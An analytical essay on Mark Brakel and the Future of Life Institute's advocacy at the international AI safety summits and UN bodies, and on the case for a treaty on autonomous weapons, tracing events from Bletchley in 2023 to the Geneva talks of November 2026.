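Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had sent its advice in September, in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). Brakel's name is on the cover, though he credits a colleague with the work. FLI wanted governments to meet every six months, require independent audits of dangerous systems and appoint a working group to design a global AI agency in time for the next summit. It urged Britain to invite China and to leave autonomous weapons off the agenda, so that a dispute over them would not hold up civilian AI safety.

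FLI got the meetings it had sought, but not the agency. The 28 countries present acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. South Korea agreed to host a second summit six months later, and France agreed to host a third. Britain had at first invited China only for the opening day, but Brakel said on the second morning that the invitation now covered both days. He welcomed seeing Chinese and American officials on one stage, and doubted that Beijing or Washington could have arranged it. He feared that the two countries would otherwise each gather allies around a separate set of rules.

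He was less happy with "responsible scaling", an approach that had become popular in the weeks before the summit. Under Anthropic's version, a company defines levels of danger, tests its models against them and stops if its safeguards fall short. Brakel thought the commitments helpful, partly because legislators could use them to decide where to set rules. But he agreed with critics that calling scaling "responsible" does not make AI safe. A company also has to make a profit, he said, so only enforced rules could stop a careless competitor from gaining an advantage. When Docker suggested that responsible scaling might be the most that politics would allow, Brakel replied, "I'm not sure if now is the time for pragmatism," and said that in February he would have laughed at the idea of a government summit on AI safety.

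To support his criticism, Brakel cited the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), which marks 17 proposals against 12 criteria. Anthropic's policy meets five. It does not include government registration, compulsory outside audits or liability for harm. The comparison is lopsided, because a company cannot create a public register or change liability law alone. FLI also chose the criteria and gave its own plan 11 out of 12. The only proposal with full marks is "Shut it All Down" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants an indefinite worldwide halt, so the scorecard is a better measure of strictness than of quality.

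FLI's own plan uses Anthropic's four levels and attaches legal duties to them. A model can fall into a level because of either its abilities or the computing power used to train it.

| Level | Computing power | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: negligible harm | No trigger | No duties | No duties |
| 2: minor harm | No trigger | Company registers with national authority | National authorities audit the model |
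| 3: major harm | 10²⁶ operations | National authority approves safety plan | National authorities approve a numerical bound on the risk |
| 4: could lead to human-level AI | 10²⁷ operations | International agency approves safety plan | International agency certifies a proof of safety |

The top level amounts to a ban, because a developer would have to prove formally that its model was controllable and aligned with human values, and nobody knows how to write "human values" as a specification that a proof could check. Until the agency existed, the UN Security Council would have to approve each such system, so the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

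Brakel may have given up on pragmatism too early, since company frameworks were the part that governments could use. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents agreed to publish such frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The EU's Code of Practice then gave these frameworks a legal purpose.

### From Seoul to Delhi

The Seoul summit also received the first version of an international scientific report on AI safety. FLI had wanted a design for a global agency by then, but governments had not produced one. They were instead linking their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Some of these institutes held a first joint meeting in San Francisco that November.

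FLI asked for less at the Paris summit of February 2025. Its advice, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), came from Imane Bello, who led its summit work. FLI no longer asked for the global agency or the licences for large training runs. It now wanted companies to commit to independent checks and governments to agree on red lines, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human control. It again asked for a larger Chinese role. It also suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for the countries with the most capable AI to discuss its dangers and one for a wider group to discuss its public benefits.

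In the official statement from the Paris summit, by contrast, participants from more than 100 countries gave priority to the public interest, sustainable development and closing digital divides (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign it. In a comment to Euronews (2025), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, criticised "appeasing words that lack substance" and said the next summit had to "reset the conversation".

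The next host, India, called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The gap between summits had also grown from six months to nine and then twelve, while the models improved faster.

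Brakel had warned at Bletchley that ceremony "doesn't create enforcement agencies or hard law" and had left it to later summits to provide them, but none did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of these efforts, finds that many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it came from a separate negotiation and mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The summits probably sped up the creation of safety institutes and company frameworks, but they have so far failed to produce a binding agreement on advanced AI.

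### Three jobs for international institutions

Brakel wanted joint research, a faster way to reach scientific agreement, and enforcement. He did not expect one organisation to do all three.

Brakel's model for research was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that governments fund together. An AI version would move some development out of private companies and put it under shared government oversight. It could start with a few countries and would not need a single site, since AI researchers have no particle accelerator to share. Docker pointed out that today's leading AI companies also began with promises of safety and ended up accelerating the race. Brakel answered that governments would have to hold private companies back, for example with a hard limit on their computing power. Without enforced limits on those companies, the joint laboratory would be another competitor in the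 race.

Others at Bletchley had proposed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to build scientific agreement. Brakel was "not too excited", given how climate policy had gone. He wanted a quicker process that industry could not disrupt by promoting a handful of dissenting papers. Governments have largely met the demand for speed. Bengio's team published the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, fourteen months after Bletchley, with the backing of 30 countries, the UN and the EU. The climate panel usually takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. But experts still disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and a faster report cannot settle that.

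Brakel said enforcement was the hardest part and should begin with the countries exposing the world to the greatest risk. Waiting for all 193 UN members, he said, would take too long. Starting with those countries would leave most of humanity without a say at first, which troubled him. He compared the people left out to those in countries without nuclear weapons, who would suffer in a nuclear winter they had no part in starting. He hoped to bring more countries in later but doubted consultation would ever be perfect.

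Brakel's approach works only if Washington and Beijing agree, and Kratsios's speech ruled that out for now. Maxime Fournes of the campaign group PauseAI would start with willing countries instead. He argues that enough of them can build a framework that the United States eventually joins or has to live with, as happened with the Paris climate agreement and EU data protection law. That could work for products, because American companies want to sell in Europe. It would do much less about a model that an American company trains and uses only at home. For such a model, Brakel's approach of starting with Washington and Beijing makes more sense, even though it is unlikely to succeed.

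Limits on computing power would give an enforcer something to measure. Brakel called caps on the largest training runs an important part of the discussion. He wanted governments first to find out who in their countries had large amounts of computing power, and to ask chip makers whether they could add a way to switch off big clusters without seeing what anyone was doing on them. Docker objected that a gaming PC would one day be able to train a model as capable as GPT-4. Brakel replied that governments can also influence how hardware develops. The Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, had sold to anyone who could pay until the American, Dutch and Japanese governments agreed on restrictions. He accepted that the limits would not last, but thought them worth having if they gave governments time to write better rules. FLI's plan would let the international agency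 lower its thresholds as algorithms improved. That would help for a while, but each reduction would bring more ordinary users under the limits.

### What the UN built

The UN has gone further than the summits in creating permanent institutions, but not in enforcement. In October 2023 the Secretary-General appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members included FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report, published in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It left an agency with powers to inspect and enforce for later, if the risks grew. Days afterwards, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that included both proposals. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts, who report every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with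 its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026.

The panel does one of the three jobs Brakel described, and its annual reports should suit his wish for speed. The dialogue gives smaller countries a voice, which he worried they would lack. But it starts with universal membership, which he wanted to leave until later, and it cannot bind anyone. The UN has not created a joint laboratory or set a limit on computing power.

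FLI has had an official part in this work as the "civil society champion" for AI under the Secretary-General's 2020 Digital Cooperation Roadmap. The role lets FLI join the discussion but not vote. Tallinn's seat probably mattered more, but the body he sat on still recommended waiting on the agency that FLI had wanted designed by May 2024.

### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI increased its demands as governments did less. In October 2025 it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and strong public support for it. FLI also continues to campaign for a global agreement to share AI's benefits and reduce its dangers.

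The 2025 demand improves on the pause letter by ending when conditions are met instead of after an arbitrary six months. Someone would still have to decide when scientists agree and the public consents, and no international body has that authority. SCAI's contributor page lists Brakel for its April 2025 conference in Singapore, where researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, drew up shared priorities for safety research.

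He had already argued at Bletchley, after walking past PauseAI protesters, that developers who believe their work could lead to extinction should get other people's permission before they continue. He said people have no general right to be consulted about new technology, and that nobody held a vote on the wheel.

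## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Brakel accepts that armies have good reasons to want autonomous weapons. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in November 2023, he named speed and scale as the main attractions. If an enemy's weapons choose their own targets, an army that waits for a person to approve each shot will lose the exchange of fire. Soldiers also need food and sleep, and a government can lose public support for a war when its soldiers die.

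He also expects these weapons to help weaker countries. Only the largest powers could afford huge fleets of fighter jets and tanks, but anyone can buy a small drone online and adapt it, and the software that guides it costs almost nothing to copy.

### What worries him

Brakel bases his moral objection on a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who now studies military AI. In Afghanistan, the Taliban sent a girl of about six or seven to scout his position. Brakel says the laws of war made her a combatant, since they set no minimum age. A lawyer would more likely call her a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, but she could have lost her protection from attack either way. Scharre felt he could not shoot her, but Brakel thinks an autonomous weapon would have.

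The law permits some killings that a decent person would refuse to carry out, and nobody can list them all in advance. This remains a problem even though an engineer could program a weapon never to fire at children, and a machine would not kill out of fear or revenge, as soldiers sometimes do. Egypt's delegate took a similar view the day before the interview, telling other governments that an algorithm must never fully control a decision to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

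Brakel's second concern is accountability. He imagines a Ukrainian or Russian soldier who presses a button and launches 10,000 drones, one of which kills an enemy who has already raised his hands. That killing is a war crime if a person commits it, but the soldier neither chose the victim nor knew about him. Responsibility would be even harder to assign for an autonomous submarine that someone activated months earlier. The accountability problem may be smaller than Brakel suggests, because a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will attack may already be breaking the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives a better reason for new rules, which is that without a specific agreement, governments can disagree about how the general laws of war apply to these weapons.

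International security worries Brakel most. He pictures the United States and China deploying large numbers of autonomous weapons, trained on classified data, around Taiwan. One system mistakes a ray of sunlight, or another machine's movement, for an attack. The other side's weapons respond, and within seconds both countries have lost so much that they feel they must retaliate. Something similar nearly happened in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Brakel says engineers can fix civilian AI after it fails, but an army cannot properly test a weapon in battle conditions beforehand. Docker, his interviewer, added that an enemy could paint a pattern on a vehicle to make a drone misidentify it.

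Brakel also fears that groups such as Hamas or Hezbollah could use drones to hunt people by ethnicity, and gives the example of "Jewish males between 18 and 22". A treaty would not bind such groups directly. It could restrict the weapons that governments build and export, but if Brakel is right about cheap drones and copied software, a determined group could get around those restrictions.

### When the enemy has the same weapons

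Many supporters of autonomous weapons assume that their own side will have the only ones or the best ones. Brakel calls this the fallacy of sole ownership. He understands why a soldier who has lost a friend in battle would want machines to take the risk, and he thinks the argument works for an American fighting a poorly equipped group like ISIS. But against an opponent with similar technology, these weapons could start a much larger war.

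This is a good answer to anyone who expects permanent superiority. But a general facing an equal opponent could accept it and still want the weapons because, as Brakel's own point about speed implies, having none while the enemy has thousands would be worse. Both armies might be safer if neither had autonomous weapons, but neither becomes safer by giving them up alone. His argument is therefore a strong case for an agreement between rivals, but a much weaker one for signing a treaty that a rival has rejected.

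### Two ways to write the rules

Brakel described two possible designs for a treaty. One would require commanders to keep "meaningful human control" over every weapon, a general duty like the existing ones to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. The other would set stricter rules for weapons that target people than for those that target military objects such as tanks, planes and ships. He reasons that a weapon that targets only tanks is less likely to break the law, and that nobody could use it to commit genocide as they could with drones that recognise faces.

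He did not offer treaty wording for either, but his descriptions imply different results for particular weapons.

| Weapon | Meaningful human control | Stricter rules for targeting people |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator picks each target | Permits | Permits |
| Ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles while an officer supervises | Permits, if the officer can limit and stop it | Permits |
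| Drone that searches for tanks alone | Permits only within limits a commander really controls | Permits, under lighter rules |
| Submarine that patrols for months and sinks warships unprompted | Forbids | Permits, under lighter rules |
| Swarm that hunts people by facial features | Forbids | Forbids |

The second design is easier to check, because a drone's target list is more definite than how attentive an officer is. But it restricts attacks on ships and planes the least, and a war over Taiwan would probably begin with such attacks. Requiring meaningful human control addresses that danger, provided "meaningful" rules out an exhausted officer who, every few seconds, approves whatever the machine suggests. Armies would also have to give up some of the speed they want.

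In its position paper on autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute exempts systems with a human "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision to attack. As far as the institute knows, this exemption covers every system in use in drone warfare. That may no longer be true. According to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, activists now say that armies have used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, although the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use in August 2026. In a joint appeal that month, the two organizations called machines' targeting of humans "a moral red line". A treaty could ban weapons that target people and require human control over the rest.

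### Can a treaty work without the largest armies?

Brakel thought a treaty would matter even if China or the United States refused to sign. He said Turkey could export autonomous weapons without restriction, and that countries in North Africa and elsewhere had a legitimate interest in stopping their spread. He also thought the two countries might use the treaty's terms in a private agreement about Taiwan, even if neither could accept them in public. Once enough countries had signed, he said, the treaty would become a norm that put pressure on the rest.

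His evidence for that pressure was the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined, but Brakel said it followed the treaty everywhere except on the Korean Peninsula. He described American policy correctly. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* reports that the Biden administration had promised in June 2022 not to use these mines outside Korea.

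That policy was only sixteen months old when he spoke, however. President Trump had cancelled Obama's version in 2020, when the White House said the restrictions could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". According to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, Biden undercut his own policy in late 2024 by sending mines to Ukraine. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo lifting the ban, which had applied everywhere except Korea, and describing the change as a "force multiplier".

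Brakel could instead point out that American forces are known to have used anti-personnel mines only once in the three decades before the interview, in Afghanistan in 2002. The norm probably helped, though the United States also fought few wars in that time where such mines would have been much use.

The Mine Ban Treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025. Finland left on 10 January 2026, six months after giving notice, and Poland was due to follow early that year. The Finnish government cited its worsening security, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) counts these departures as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

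Russia's neighbours have tried what Brakel recommends. According to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026), they gradually joined the landmine treaty although Russia, China and the United States stayed out, then reconsidered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* describes their worry as "unilateral disarmament". The worry would be greater with autonomous weapons. If these weapons help small countries against large ones, as Brakel believes, a treaty without Russia would require Estonia to give up a weapon that it needs more than Russia does. Estonia might sign in peacetime and leave when war looked likely, which is when the treaty would matter most.

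If stricter rules applied only to weapons that target people, Estonia would have to give up less, because it could keep drones that attack tanks. But the Ottawa Convention makes a similar distinction, banning anti-personnel mines and allowing anti-vehicle mines, and the Baltic states still withdrew from it.

The withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that a norm holds best where its members do not face a hostile army outside it. They do not show that such norms are worthless, since most members have stayed. Brakel's claim is therefore convincing for exports to North Africa but not for Taiwan, where both likely combatants would be outside the treaty. His hope for a private deal there is plausible but depends entirely on the two governments. Scharre, whose story Brakel borrowed, starts from the problem of countries that would stay outside a treaty. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving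 Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he asks what limits the United States, Russia and China could accept. For civilian AI, Brakel himself wanted to start with the leading countries.

Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, says the argument over a binding treaty has brought the debate to an impasse. Governments could reduce the danger around Taiwan without a treaty by agreeing on shared rules for testing weapons, or by setting up a hotline for when one malfunctions. Neither measure would stop a government from selling drones that hunt people, so Brakel still has a case for banning those.

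### The campaign, and the AI Act's exemption

FLI was working on autonomous weapons before Brakel arrived. In September 2020 it hosted a consultation on AI and peace as part of its UN role. FLI's *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022) says the discussion showed a need to "move beyond guiding principles". On 16 February 2023 Brakel and his colleague Anna Hehir hosted a panel with the computer scientist Stuart Russell at REAIM, a summit on military AI in The Hague (Future of Life Institute, 2023). Later that month, at a conference in Costa Rica, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a treaty.

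According to AIDAQ, Brakel has also briefed the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva and the defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. AIDAQ does not give the dates or contents of these briefings, so they are evidence that he had access to both bodies, but not that he influenced them.

In Brussels, by contrast, Brakel was content to leave weapons out of the AI Act, which does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. He said that NATO countries, including those in the EU, were too divided on autonomous weapons and that military rules would probably have prevented any agreement on the Act. Leaving weapons out was sensible, especially as the EU treaties leave national security to member states. He was less happy that a company in Slovakia could build an AI system for export to Uganda without following the Act, since governments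 could use such exports for surveillance. But accepting the military exemption meant relying on a separate treaty to control weapons, which does not yet exist.

### From the 2023 vote to Geneva

Brakel said a UN resolution showed "global consensus around the need to put in limits", and that it had passed with "I think, six no votes and over 160 yes votes". His figures were close to those of the vote on 1 November 2023, the day before the interview, when the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved Austria's resolution by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The full Assembly adopted it that December by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records the United States in favour, Russia and India against, and China and Turkey abstaining.

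Brakel read too much into the vote, though. The resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views, and a country could want a report without wanting a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 countries in favour of a treaty, which is a majority but well short of the 164 that voted for the resolution.

The United States later changed sides. In November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing two resolutions on the risks of military AI, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). On 29 October 2026 the disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a stronger text that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Løvold,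 who works for a group that supports a treaty, also cites a poll commissioned by FLI in which 94% of British respondents wanted a treaty to control AI weapons.

That majority was not enough in Geneva the following month, where talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 member countries of this 1980 agreement decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Most countries there backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how these countries weakened the plan through the final night to win over Moscow and Washington. Russia reportedly rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November, the last day of the conference, governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, without deciding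 whether it would be legally binding.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it pessimistically. FLI's Max Tegmark complained that governments had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026, an appeal Brakel welcomed as "really quite unique". With weeks of 2026 left, governments have not formally begun those negotiations. Even if the new talks succeed, their result will come two years late and may be voluntary. Supporters could still write a treaty outside the consensus rule, as others did for landmines in 1997, but almost certainly without the United States and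 Russia.
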